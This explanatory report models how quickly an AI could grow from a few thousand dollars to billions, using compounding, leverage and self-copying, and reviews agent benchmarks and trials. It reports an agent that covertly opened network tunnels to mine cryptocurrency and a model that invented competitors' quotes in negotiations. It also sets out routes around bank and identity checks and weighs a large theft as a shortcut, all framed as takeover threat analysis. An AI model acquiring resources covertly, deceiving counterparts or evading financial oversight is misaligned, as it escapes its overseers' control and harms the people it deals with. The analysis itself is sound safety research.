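# How fast an AI could scale from zero to large economic resources

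## What does it mean for an AI to have large economic resources?

In AI safety research, resource acquisition is the gathering of money, computing power or other useful assets by an AI system, whether or not anyone asked for it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) notes that researchers commonly class it as a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that suggests a system could do great harm. It is a concern because money helps with almost any goal. A system trying to cure a disease or win at chess could do more with a larger budget, so it might seek money as a means to that goal.

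The concern is greatest for misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. There is little evidence so far of such systems seeking money. Marino and Juels cite a case at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, where researchers discovered that an AI agent they were developing (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) had, without being told to, opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency.

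Suppose that a more capable system of this kind starts with no money, or with a few thousand dollars, and seeks control of billions. How long it would need affects which dangers the money could contribute to. Humans could lose control to AI within days to months (a fast takeover) or over years to decades (a gradual takeover). An AI that needs ten years to grow rich can use its wealth only in a gradual takeover, and people would have those ten years to notice.

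### Revenue, profit, wealth, valuation and control

"Billions of dollars" can refer to several quantities, and an actor can have one without the others. Revenue is what customers pay over a period, before costs. Profit is what remains after costs, and an actor with no lenders or investors can reinvest only its profit. Wealth is the value of everything an actor owns at a given moment, minus its debts. A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, usually the price they paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares. Control is the power to direct the use of money or property, whoever owns it.

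Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an example of how widely a company's revenue, valuation and profit can differ. Its revenue run rate, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that at about the same time investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. They bought roughly a fifteenth of the company, and the valuation extrapolates the price they paid to the rest of it, so Anthropic received $65 billion to spend from the deal, not $965 billion. According to the financial data firm PitchBook (2026), Anthropic had deployed $126.8 billion of capital and had no cumulative free cash flow, which is the cash left over after running costs and investment.

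Controlling resources is also different from owning them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes a data centre in Indiana, with an estimated capital cost of $39.3 billion, where Anthropic uses the AI chips but Amazon owns them.

An AI has large economic resources when it can direct large sums for long enough to spend them on its own ends, even if someone else legally owns the money. For an AI with its own aims, control matters more than ownership, since rented chips run as well as owned ones. A system that placed trades for a pension fund would direct billions without owning a dollar, but only for as long as the fund allowed it. Several payment products now let agents spend from a customer's bank account, and the customer or the bank can cut the agent off. A cryptocurrency wallet gives firmer control, because anyone with its secret key can spend from it and nobody can reverse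 the payment. Marino and Juels mention an agent named Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, which shows that people had already given a program that could misread a sum access to at least that much money.

### A ladder from $1,000 to $1 trillion

Ten doublings turn $1,000 into $1,024,000. Each further factor of 1,000 takes about ten more, so reaching $1 billion takes about twenty doublings and reaching $1 trillion about thirty. At a steady growth rate, going from $1,000 to $1 million takes as long as going from $1 billion to $1 trillion, even though the second gain is a million times larger.

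The value of these sums to an AI depends mostly on the price of computing power, which is usually measured by the hourly rent of an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October 2026 and the median advertised offer at $3.53, though EconoTimes is a minor outlet and does not name its indexes. Large cloud companies charge more. Amazon's reserved rate was $5.97 in October, according to the updated version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). About $3 an hour is a reasonable estimate for a buyer who shops around.

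An AI can also pay to run a trained model without renting whole chips. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a reported operating cost of about one dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, under certain configurations. The strongest models cost more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that building a data center typically takes $44 billion in capital per gigawatt of server power. The table applies these three prices to each sum.

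| Sum | Doublings from $1,000 | H100 chips at $3 an hour | Copies of a cheap agent at $1 an hour | Server power built at $44 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | 1 for two weeks | 1 for six weeks | negligible |
| $1 million | about 10 | 38 for a year | 114 for a year | 23 kilowatts |
| $1 billion | about 20 | 38,000 for a year | 114,000 for a year | 23 megawatts |
| $1 trillion | about 30 | 38 million for a year | 114 million for a year | 23 gigawatts |

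A thousand dollars pays for an experiment. Large models need several chips at once, and a thousand dollars covers only 42 hours on a server with eight H100s. A million dollars, the budget of a small start-up, covers nearly five such servers for a year.

A billion dollars is a large sum for a company but a modest one at the frontier of AI. It would rent 38,000 chips for a year, over a third of what the leading data centres held in mid-2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in the world among the sites it tracks, with computing power equivalent to an estimated 818,000 of these chips. Owning and running a one-gigawatt site, about the size of New Carlisle, costs some $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, so a billion dollars would cover about six weeks.

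At a trillion dollars, the relevant comparisons are whole industries and states. The four largest cloud companies together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of server power, and at $44 billion per gigawatt a trillion dollars would build all of them again with about $300 billion left over. In practice, there are too few chips to spend that much on computing. A trillion dollars would cover the rent on 38 million H100s, but by late 2025 chipmakers had delivered the equivalent of only about 15 million. Electricity is just as hard a limit. With cooling and other overheads, the 23 gigawatts of servers that a trillion dollars would build would need roughly 27 to 34 gigawatts of supply, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at around 90 per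 cent of the United Kingdom's generation capacity.

Even far below that level, having money does not guarantee access to computing power. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that in early 2026 on-demand rental chips of every type were sold out, and customers who held them would not give them up. An hour on Nvidia's newer B300 chip cost $7.19 in late November 2026, up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. An AI with a fixed amount of cash would have lost more than a third of its purchasing power in B300 hours over that year. Building its own data centre would not get an AI around a shortage quickly, since the large sites in Epoch AI's 2025 survey took, or were due to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power.

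### How an AI differs from a human entrepreneur

Most of what economists know about growing rich concerns people and firms. An AI is not much like either, and some of the differences make it easier for an AI to grow rich while others make it harder.

An AI's great advantage is that it can be in many places at once. If it can obtain its own program files, it can expand a profitable line of work by renting another machine and starting a second copy, whereas a human founder must recruit and train people. The new copy starts with the same knowledge as the first. Each copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, about four times the hours of a full-time employee. Qu and colleagues treat this copying as reproduction because every copy can earn money, cover its own costs and start more copies.

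However, an AI has to pay for every hour of thought, whereas a person can think for free and can live for a while without income on savings or help from relatives. According to Qu and colleagues, an agent can support itself if E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is its total operating cost over the same period. The cost consists of running the model, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. Copying an agent multiplies both its revenue and its cost, so if an agent earns 90 cents for every dollar of cost, a hundred copies lose money a hundred times as fast.

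These running costs also affect what "starting from zero" means. An AI with no money can run only if somebody else pays, whether that is its developer, a user, or a company whose servers it has broken into. An AI with $1,000 and running costs of $1 an hour has about six weeks to start covering its costs.

When an AI runs as many copies, its wealth also depends on how the copies hold their money. Qu and colleagues distinguish arrangements in which each copy has its own wallet, arrangements in which all copies share one, and a mixed form in which copies pass part of their surplus to the developer. A thousand copies with $1 million each amount to a billionaire only if they act together. A shared wallet solves this problem, but it also lets whoever controls it stop all the copies at once.

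An AI is also not a legal person. It cannot own a house, sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name, and many countries require banks to verify their customers' identities. Marino and Juels describe banks as a chokepoint because they can monitor transactions, halt them and freeze accounts, and governments use them to do so. An AI therefore needs a person or company to act for it, knowingly or not, or else it must use only cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues list services that already accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models, and an emerging group of cloud providers that accept it for computing power. But exchanges, where holders swap tokens for ordinary money, often have to check identities too, and some issuers of stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them. Marino and Juels point to lax exchanges and services that make transactions harder to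 trace as ways around these checks. These methods may work for thousands of dollars, but it is much less clear that they would work for a data centre, whose owner needs land, permits, a grid connection and a supplier willing to ship the chips.

### What sets the speed

How much wealth an AI can accumulate, and how soon, depends on how much money it starts with, how fast that money grows, the most it can earn, and how likely someone is to stop it.

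An AI that starts with $1 million needs about 10 doublings to reach $1 billion, half as many as one that starts with $1,000. A single early gift, theft or lucky trade can therefore halve the number of doublings an AI needs.

Growth is easiest to compare by doubling time, the time a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. Going from $1,000 to $1 billion takes about twenty doublings. An AI would have to double its money every four and a half days to do this in three months, the timescale of a fast takeover, but only every six months to do it in ten years.

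Every money-making strategy has a capacity, the largest sum it can absorb before extra money earns nothing. Most simple extrapolations of an AI's wealth fail because they ignore this limit. A strategy that doubles $1,000 in a week may not be able to absorb $1 million. The AI would then have to find another line of business, and then another, each large enough for the money it has by then.

An AI could be stopped by the arrest of its human helpers, frozen accounts, a cloud provider that closes its servers, or rivals or victims who fight back. Small risks add up over many doublings. If each of the twenty doublings carried a 10 per cent chance of ending the enterprise, an AI would complete them all about 12 per cent of the time; at 5 per cent, it would succeed about 36 per cent of the time. These risk levels are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true ones. Copies change the odds. Qu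 and colleagues argue that a line of agents persists when new copies come online faster than others can take them down. However, a line that survives this way can still lose the money in every wallet that somebody seizes.

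## How long does it take to turn thousands into billions by reinvesting?

Compound growth happens when earnings go back into whatever produced them, so that the next earnings are larger. A sum W₀ growing at a steady rate r becomes W = W₀e^(rt) after a time t, where e is about 2.718. Rearranging gives the time needed to reach a target W:

T = ln(W/W₀) / r

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and r is the natural log of the yearly growth factor, so money that doubles every year has r = ln 2 = 0.693. Growing from $1,000 to $1 billion is a millionfold increase, and ln(1,000,000) = 13.8. Dividing 13.8 by 0.693 gives 19.9 doublings, however long each one takes.

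| Speed | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Time from $1,000 to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1.1 | 7.3 years | 145 years |
| 66% a year | 1.66 | 16 months | 27 years |
| Tenfold a year | 10 | 3.6 months | 6 years |
| Doubling every three months | 16 | 3 months | 5 years |
| Doubling every month | 4,096 | 1 month | 20 months |

The 66 per cent row is based on the Medallion fund, run by the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, which has one of the best long records in finance. The fund averaged 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 without a losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The row slightly overstates the fund's growth because its returns varied from year to year. For example, a fund that gains 100 per cent one year and loses 50 per cent the next has an average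 return of 25 per cent, yet it ends where it began. Medallion's compound rate was 63.3 per cent, according to the finance professor Bradford Cornell's figures in CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research*, and at that rate a millionfold gain takes 28 years. An AI would therefore need more than very good investment returns to get from thousands to billions within a few years.

### How much of its earnings an AI can put back

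The growth rate is the return on capital multiplied by the reinvestment rate, which is the share of earnings put back into the business. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models the growth of an AI company's capital as operating profit times the share reinvested, plus outside financing. An enterprise that earns 100 per cent a year on its capital, compounded continuously, takes 13.8 years to grow a millionfold if it reinvests all its earnings, and 27.6 years if it reinvests half.

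Without reinvestment, money grows linearly. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who learns results in advance and can bet at even odds. If such a gambler starts with $1,000, knows every result for certain, and stakes everything once a week, he has $1 billion after 20 weeks. He would need about 19,000 years if he staked only $1,000 each week.

An AI doesn't have to support a household, so it could reinvest nearly all of its profit, but it would struggle to make a profit on a small sum. An agent that costs $1 an hour to run costs $8,760 a year, so with $1,000 of capital it would need an annual return of 876 per cent to break even. At Medallion's average return, it would need about $13,000 of capital. An AI that starts with $1,000 therefore has to sell work first or have someone else pay for its computing, because ordinary investment returns won't cover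 its running costs.

### What risk does to the growth rate

Kelly was mainly interested in a gambler whose tips are sometimes wrong. If the tips are right 90 per cent of the time and he stakes everything on each bet, his $1,000 grows on average to $127 million after twenty bets. But he has only a 12 per cent chance of having $1 billion at that point, and an 88 per cent chance of having nothing. If he keeps betting this way indefinitely, he is certain to go broke.

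Kelly showed that he does better in the long run by staking a fixed fraction f of his money each time. If q is the chance that a tip is right, his money grows in the long run by

G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f)

doublings per bet. This is largest when f = 2q − 1. With tips that are right 90 per cent of the time, he should stake 80 per cent, and he then gains about 0.53 doublings per bet. A millionfold gain takes him around 38 bets instead of 20, and no run of losses takes his last dollar. With tips that are right 60 per cent of the time, he should stake only 20 per cent and would need almost 700 bets.

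The same reasoning puts a limit on investing. Brockwell (2021), in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment*, derives it for an investor who can borrow and who adjusts the portfolio continuously. Let m be the expected yearly return above the interest rate, σ the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns), and k the leverage, meaning the amount invested as a multiple of the investor's own money. Then the long-run growth rate, over and above interest, is

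km − k²σ²/2

The gain rises in proportion to leverage, but the penalty rises with its square, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. A 10 per cent loss followed by a 10 per cent gain leaves an investor down 1 per cent, or 4 per cent with twice the leverage. Growth is fastest at k = m/σ², where it equals half the square of the Sharpe ratio, m/σ, which measures return per unit of risk.

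An investor with a Sharpe ratio of 2 can therefore multiply their money by at most about 7.4 a year (a logarithmic growth rate of 2), so going from $1,000 to $1 billion takes at least seven years or so. With a ratio of 1, it takes about 28 years, and doing it in one year would require a ratio of about 5.3. Brooks, Tsuji and Villalon (2019), in *Superstar Investors*, calculated a ratio of 0.45 for the US stock market from 1977 to 2016 and 0.74 for Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway.

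Seven years is also optimistic for an AI with a ratio of 2, because it has to borrow heavily to grow that fast. If its investments have a volatility of 20 per cent, it grows fastest with a leverage of 10, so it must find lenders who will put up nine dollars for each dollar of its own. If nobody will lend to it, the formula gives 36 years.

Few investors would want to use the growth-maximizing leverage even if they could. Brockwell simulated a mix of US shares and bonds at that leverage from 2001 to 2021, assuming free borrowing. The portfolio turned $100,000 into $3 million, but lost almost 90 per cent of its value between December 2007 and March 2009. At 30 per cent of that leverage, the result was $576,000 and the worst fall was 42 per cent. An AI that pays for its computing out of the same money might be unable to sit out a 90 per cent fall, even if a person could. Medallion seems to have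 stayed far below the growth-maximizing leverage. Brockwell estimates from its annual returns that the fund had a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7 and used about 7 per cent of that leverage. At full leverage, a ratio of 2.7 would in theory give a millionfold gain in under four years, but the returns don't show that the fund could have borrowed and traded on that scale.

Taking too much risk is worse than taking too little. Twice the growth-maximizing leverage eliminates all growth above interest, while half of it gives up only a quarter of that growth. An AI that believed its expected return was twice the true figure would choose twice the best leverage.

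An AI might raise its Sharpe ratio by finding more unrelated bets, because the squares of their ratios add up. Ten unrelated strategies, each with a ratio as high as Berkshire Hathaway's, would together have a ratio of 2.3. Thousands of copies could look for such strategies, although copies of the same model would probably tend to find the same ones. Kelly's proof also depends on the same bets being available at every step, as *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) points out, and they stop being available once the stakes are too large for the market.

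Smaller stakes protect an AI from bad luck, but not from a frozen account or a seized server. If p is the chance of being wiped out at each doubling, the chance of completing n doublings is (1 − p)ⁿ. This means p must be at most 3.4 per cent for an even chance of completing twenty doublings.

Some dangers depend on elapsed time instead. Suppose that each year there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will find an AI and shut it down. If the AI doubles its money monthly, it has about a 32 per cent chance of lasting the 20 months it needs to turn thousands into billions. If it doubles its money every three months, it needs five years, and its chance of lasting that long is about 3 per cent. Growing faster reduces this kind of danger, which gives an AI a reason to take larger risks with its money than the growth formula alone would justify.

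### When the growth rate changes

Steady growth can't continue past the capacity of a business, a ceiling K that depends largely on the size of its market. The usual way to include it is to multiply growth by the share of the ceiling still unused:

dW/dt = rW(1 − W/K)

The result is a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as W approaches K. Suppose an AI starts with $1,000 and initially doubles its money every month, in a business with a ceiling of $10 million. After ten months it has $929,000, compared with the $1,024,000 it would have without a ceiling. After twenty months it has $9.9 million instead of about $1 billion.

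The curves are only 9 per cent apart after ten months, so an observer could infer very little from an AI's first million about whether it could reach a billion. A ceiling well above the target matters much less. With a ceiling of $2 billion, the AI reaches $1 billion only about a month later than with none.

The growth rate could also rise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power, and the computing power makes the AI more capable. The loop can describe a single firm or a whole economy. An AI with a few thousand dollars could hardly afford to train a better model, so it would probably benefit from this effect only late in its growth, unless someone else released a better model it could use.

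Small changes in speed add up over twenty doublings. If every doubling takes six months, all twenty take ten years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total is 4.4 years. If each takes 10 per cent longer instead, the total is almost 29 years. Extrapolating from the first few doublings is therefore unreliable, and the estimate can be too long or too short.

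### Growing by copying workers

An AI that sells its labour can reinvest by buying hardware for more copies of itself. If each copy needs hardware costing C and earns n a year after running costs, it pays for its hardware in C/n years, and the number of copies grows at the rate n/C. The number doubles in 0.69 × C/n years, which is shorter than the payback time because new copies start earning at once and help to pay for the next.

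*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the price of an H100 chip at around $30,000. Suppose each copy of an AI needs one H100 and nets $5 an hour round the clock. It earns $120 a day and pays for its chip in 250 days. If all earnings go toward chips for more copies, the number of copies doubles in about 173 days. An AI with $1,000 can't buy a chip. Starting from one copy, it takes 15 doublings to own $1 billion of hardware, or about 33,000 copies.

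| Net earnings per copy per hour | Doubling time | Time from one copy to $1 billion of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2.4 years | 36 years |
| $5 | 173 days | 7 years |
| $20 | 43 days | 21 months |
| $100 | 9 days | 4 months |

The $100 row follows a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He notes that skilled workers paid $100 an hour earn the price of an H100 in 300 hours, and that the chip's computing power may be close to that of a human brain. He was describing future AI that can do everything the most productive people can, so the row applies to such systems, not to present ones. He adds that chips would cost more if the industry tried to expand output very quickly, because factories meant to run for years would have to pay for themselves much sooner. The model also leaves out wear. If chips last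 six years, the doubling time at $5 an hour rises from 173 to 196 days, and at $1 an hour it more than doubles, to five and a half years.

How much hardware each copy needs is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. Each would do as much work a day as a person does in eight hours, on tasks the models can do. That is about 15 workers per chip, with a 90 per cent interval of fewer than one to more than 600. At 15 per chip, the hardware for each worker costs about $2,000, and if each worker netted $5 an hour for eight hours' work a day, the population would double in about five weeks. A small operator would probably do worse than OpenAI, because it would have too few requests to keep its chips busy.

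Renting removes most of the initial cost but takes a large part of the earnings. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026. If a copy brings in $5 an hour, it keeps $1.08 after rent. If customers pay a month in arrears, the AI has to advance about $2,800 in rent for each new copy, and the number of copies doubles in about 75 days. That is less than half the time it takes with purchased chips, even though each copy keeps about a fifth as much. An AI could also start with a few thousand dollars instead of $30,000.

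However, a 28 per cent rise in rent would eliminate this margin. SemiAnalysis reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026. Longer contracts protect a customer from such rises but tie up money again. SemiAnalysis also reported that some AI companies have agreed to pay more than 20 per cent in advance on contracts of over four years. At Sarı's median reserved price of $3.26 an hour, 20 per cent of a four-year contract is about $23,000 per chip, most of the cost of buying one.

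If customers pay before the rent is due, a new copy needs no capital. The AI's growth then depends on finding machines and customers, not on how much money it has. Machines may be hard to find. Sarı could confirm that an H100 was available for only 30 per cent of listings, though many of the others didn't include a stock status.

Customer demand is the more fundamental limit. Working round the clock, 33,000 copies sell as many hours as more than 130,000 full-time employees, and an AI selling that much of one kind of work will probably have to lower its price. Shulman estimates that doubling computing power has historically brought the computer industry only about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, which means that revenue rises by 15 per cent while revenue per unit of computing falls by 43 per cent. At that rate, a copy that brought in $5 an hour would bring in $2.87 after one doubling, which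 is less than the rent.

This figure describes a whole industry, and a newcomer with a hundred copies would hardly affect the market price. It could also win customers by undercutting human workers. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's worth of a software engineer's work costs $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does it, against $50 to $100 for the engineer. Shulman expects the ratio of one-fifth to rise to one or more as AI becomes able to replace people across most jobs. Until then, how fast a population of copies grows depends more on how many hours of work they can sell above cost than on how fast they can pay for hardware.

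### Skipping the doublings

All of these models describe an actor that grows by reinvesting what it earns. If an actor with $1,000 gains $100 million at once, for instance through a theft, it skips 16.6 of the 19.9 doublings needed to reach $1 billion. It then has to grow its money only tenfold, which takes four and a half years instead of 27 at Medallion's average return, or ten months instead of five years for an AI that doubles its money every three months.

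A windfall also removes the risks of the doublings it replaces. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of losing everything at each doubling has about a 17 per cent chance of growing from $1,000 to $100 million. If it could attempt a single $100 million theft with a 25 per cent chance of success, the theft would be faster and safer, even if failure meant losing everything.

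## What returns have AI agents earned on small sums so far?

Several organisations have given AI agents a small real or simulated budget and recorded how much money the agents had at the end. The two best results correspond to a doubling time of about twelve weeks, which would turn $1,000 into $1 billion in under five years. Neither is good evidence that an AI could sustain that rate, because one comes from a simulation and the other from two weeks of trading. An agent that ran a real shop lost almost 40 per cent of its budget in five months.

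| Test | Money | Length | Result | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, competitive version, best model | simulated | one simulated year | $500 to $11,182 | 12 weeks |
| Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco | real | five months | $100,000 to just over $60,000 | none (halves in 7 months) |
| Alpha Arena season 1, worst of six models | real | 17 days | $10,000 to $4,126 | none (halves in 13 days) |
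| Alpha Arena season 1.5, best model | real | two weeks | up 12 per cent | 12 weeks |
| Remote Labor Index, best model | no payment | up to 24 hours per job | 41 per cent of jobs acceptable | not calculable |

### Simulated vending machines

Vending-Bench is a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes bankrupt after missing ten payments. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks a simulated vending machine and sets prices, all without human help. Sales vary with the price, season and weather. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and some deliveries never arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent's score is its bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs.

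In the competitive version, several models run rival machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. If it started with the usual $500, it multiplied its money by about 22.

One machine can sell only so much, so the twelve-week doubling time in the table is misleading because it implies that profits grew along with the balance. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, based on a steady $206 a day for 302 days. At that rate the balance grows linearly, taking two and a half days to go from $500 to $1,000 but five months to go from $31,500 to $63,000. Opus 5's result works out at only $29 a day.

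Some of the simulated profit also came from conduct that real customers and suppliers could punish. Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated, broke 11 truces with rivals, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that an earlier model, Opus 4.8, was less deceptive than its predecessors and performed worse. A misaligned AI might have no scruples about deception, but it would still lose money if customers disputed their payments or suppliers refused to deal with it.

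Computing costs would take more than half of Opus 5's profit, and perhaps nearly all of it, if the final balance doesn't already include them. A run uses 60 to 100 million output tokens, the chunks of text that a model writes. The agents' instructions price these at $100 per million, so the output from one run costs $6,000 to $10,000.

### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real customers in Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop at Anthropic. The first phase lost money because the model made mistakes and gave discounts that customers could exploit, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The second phase went better, but the two companies had changed the model, its instructions, its tools and its roles at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes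 another vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked its agent into giving away the whole stock. An AI holding its own money would be exposed to the same kind of manipulation from people with more to gain than those reporters had.

These agents made the decisions but didn't do the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and Andon Labs' staff could restock the machines for a fee.

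The company's largest published loss so far comes from Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent built on Claude models, $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the goods and interviewed job applicants, but humans still did a good deal of the work. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, monitors Luna for broken rules, and prompted it to review an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

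After about five months, just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what it cost to run the model, so sales covered none of the other expenses. Luna's pricing probably didn't help, since the agent charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

Andon Labs probably paid some of the shop's bills from other funds, which would make the true loss larger. If the takings went back into the budget, the shop spent only about $60,000 from it, which is the $40,000 now missing plus the $20,000 it took in. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month and $20,000 for computing come to $57,500, leaving about $2,500 for stock, fittings and wages.

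This single trial doesn't justify predicting that Luna's budget will keep halving every seven months, especially since new shops often lose money at first. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports brisk sales at a Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona, but it covers only the first two weeks, and brisk sales don't necessarily mean a profit.

### Trading with real money

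Trading is a more direct test of returns on capital, since it involves no staff or inventory. In the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the AI lab Nof1, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* states that no human intervened. According to DataFunTalk's *Can LLMs Trade Crypto Profitably?*, the season ran from 18 October to 4 November 2025, and only Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1 made a profit. The other four lost money. The crypto news site ForkLog gives final balances of $4,208 for Grok and $4,126 for GPT-5.

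Each model had only one run, so we can't tell how much its results would vary between runs. Balances swung widely even within the season. At one point DeepSeek was up 46 per cent and GPT-5 was down 75 per cent, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025). GPT-5 must then have gained about 65 per cent to reach its final balance, but it still came last, so few people would take that gain as a sign of skill.

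Luck could easily produce a result like this. If six traders with no skill bet independently and each has an even chance of making a profit, at least two will profit 89 per cent of the time.

The next contest, season 1.5, ended in December 2025. The winner, a version of Grok, gained 12 per cent on average over two weeks and made money in all four competitions, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). The same gain every two weeks would multiply money 19 times in a year. But this is the best result from several models, picked after the event, and the four competitions covered the same two weeks, so they aren't four independent trials.

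Two weeks is far too short to measure a trader's skill. Even an investor with a Sharpe ratio of 2, far better than Berkshire Hathaway's, needs about a year of returns before the average is two standard errors above zero and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Over two weeks, a trader with no skill and the same volatility would at least match that investor's expected gain about 35 per cent of the time.

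Running costs also matter for a small trader. At $1 an hour, an agent costs $336 to run for two weeks. The contest winner's gain of 12 per cent would cover that on a stake of $10,000, where it comes to $1,200. On $1,000 the gain would be only $120, and the agent would lose money overall.

The contests may also understate what an AI could do. Nof1's founder, Jay Zhang, told ForkLog that the organisers deliberately made the first season hard by giving the models only numerical price data, which they handle poorly, and letting them trade only a few assets. An AI trading for itself could read the news, write its own trading software and choose its markets. The contests also used 2025 models, and newer ones might do better.

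Stories from outside organised tests are even harder to judge, because people whose AI agents lose money rarely make the news. ForkLog, for example, mentions a schoolboy in rural Oklahoma who let ChatGPT manage $100 and beat the market by a wide margin.

### Freelance work

An AI with very little capital would probably have to begin by selling its work. The Remote Labor Index, created by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents can do jobs that clients have paid freelancers for. It has 240 projects from 23 fields, including design, architecture and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's and count it as a success if it is at least as good.

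The best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025 to 15.8 per cent in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record. By 10 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The latest jump depends on a single model, since the next best scored 21.3 per cent.

Nobody paid the agents, so the index gives a success rate rather than a return, but the return can be roughly estimated. In July the evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Suppose that every attempt costs $150, and that clients pay in full for acceptable work and nothing otherwise. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects were worth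 $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. An agent would break even at a success rate of 25 per cent. Fable 5 would have brought in $95 per attempt and lost money, while Fable 5.2 would have brought in $248 and made a profit.

On this estimate, the best model went from losing money to making it between July and November 2026, but the average price depends heavily on a few expensive projects. At the median price of $200, Fable 5.2 would bring in only $83 per attempt and lose 45 per cent of its stake in each round of jobs. If a round takes a month from start to payment, an AI would double its money every six weeks at the average price, while at the median price an AI starting with $1,000 typically could not afford another attempt after four months.

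The higher estimate is closer to the truth if agents succeed at expensive jobs as often as at cheap ones. The Center for AI Safety found in July that success rates didn't fall as projects took humans longer. Longer jobs usually pay more, so this finding favours the higher estimate.

Both estimates leave out platform fees, the work of finding clients and agreeing on what they want, and the bad reviews that would follow when most jobs fail. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate whole digital professions.

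An agent could avoid many failures by taking only the work it does well, such as sound effects, logos and reports. But it would have to recognise good work, which current systems do poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. An agent that overrated its work to the same degree would send clients a lot of work they would reject.

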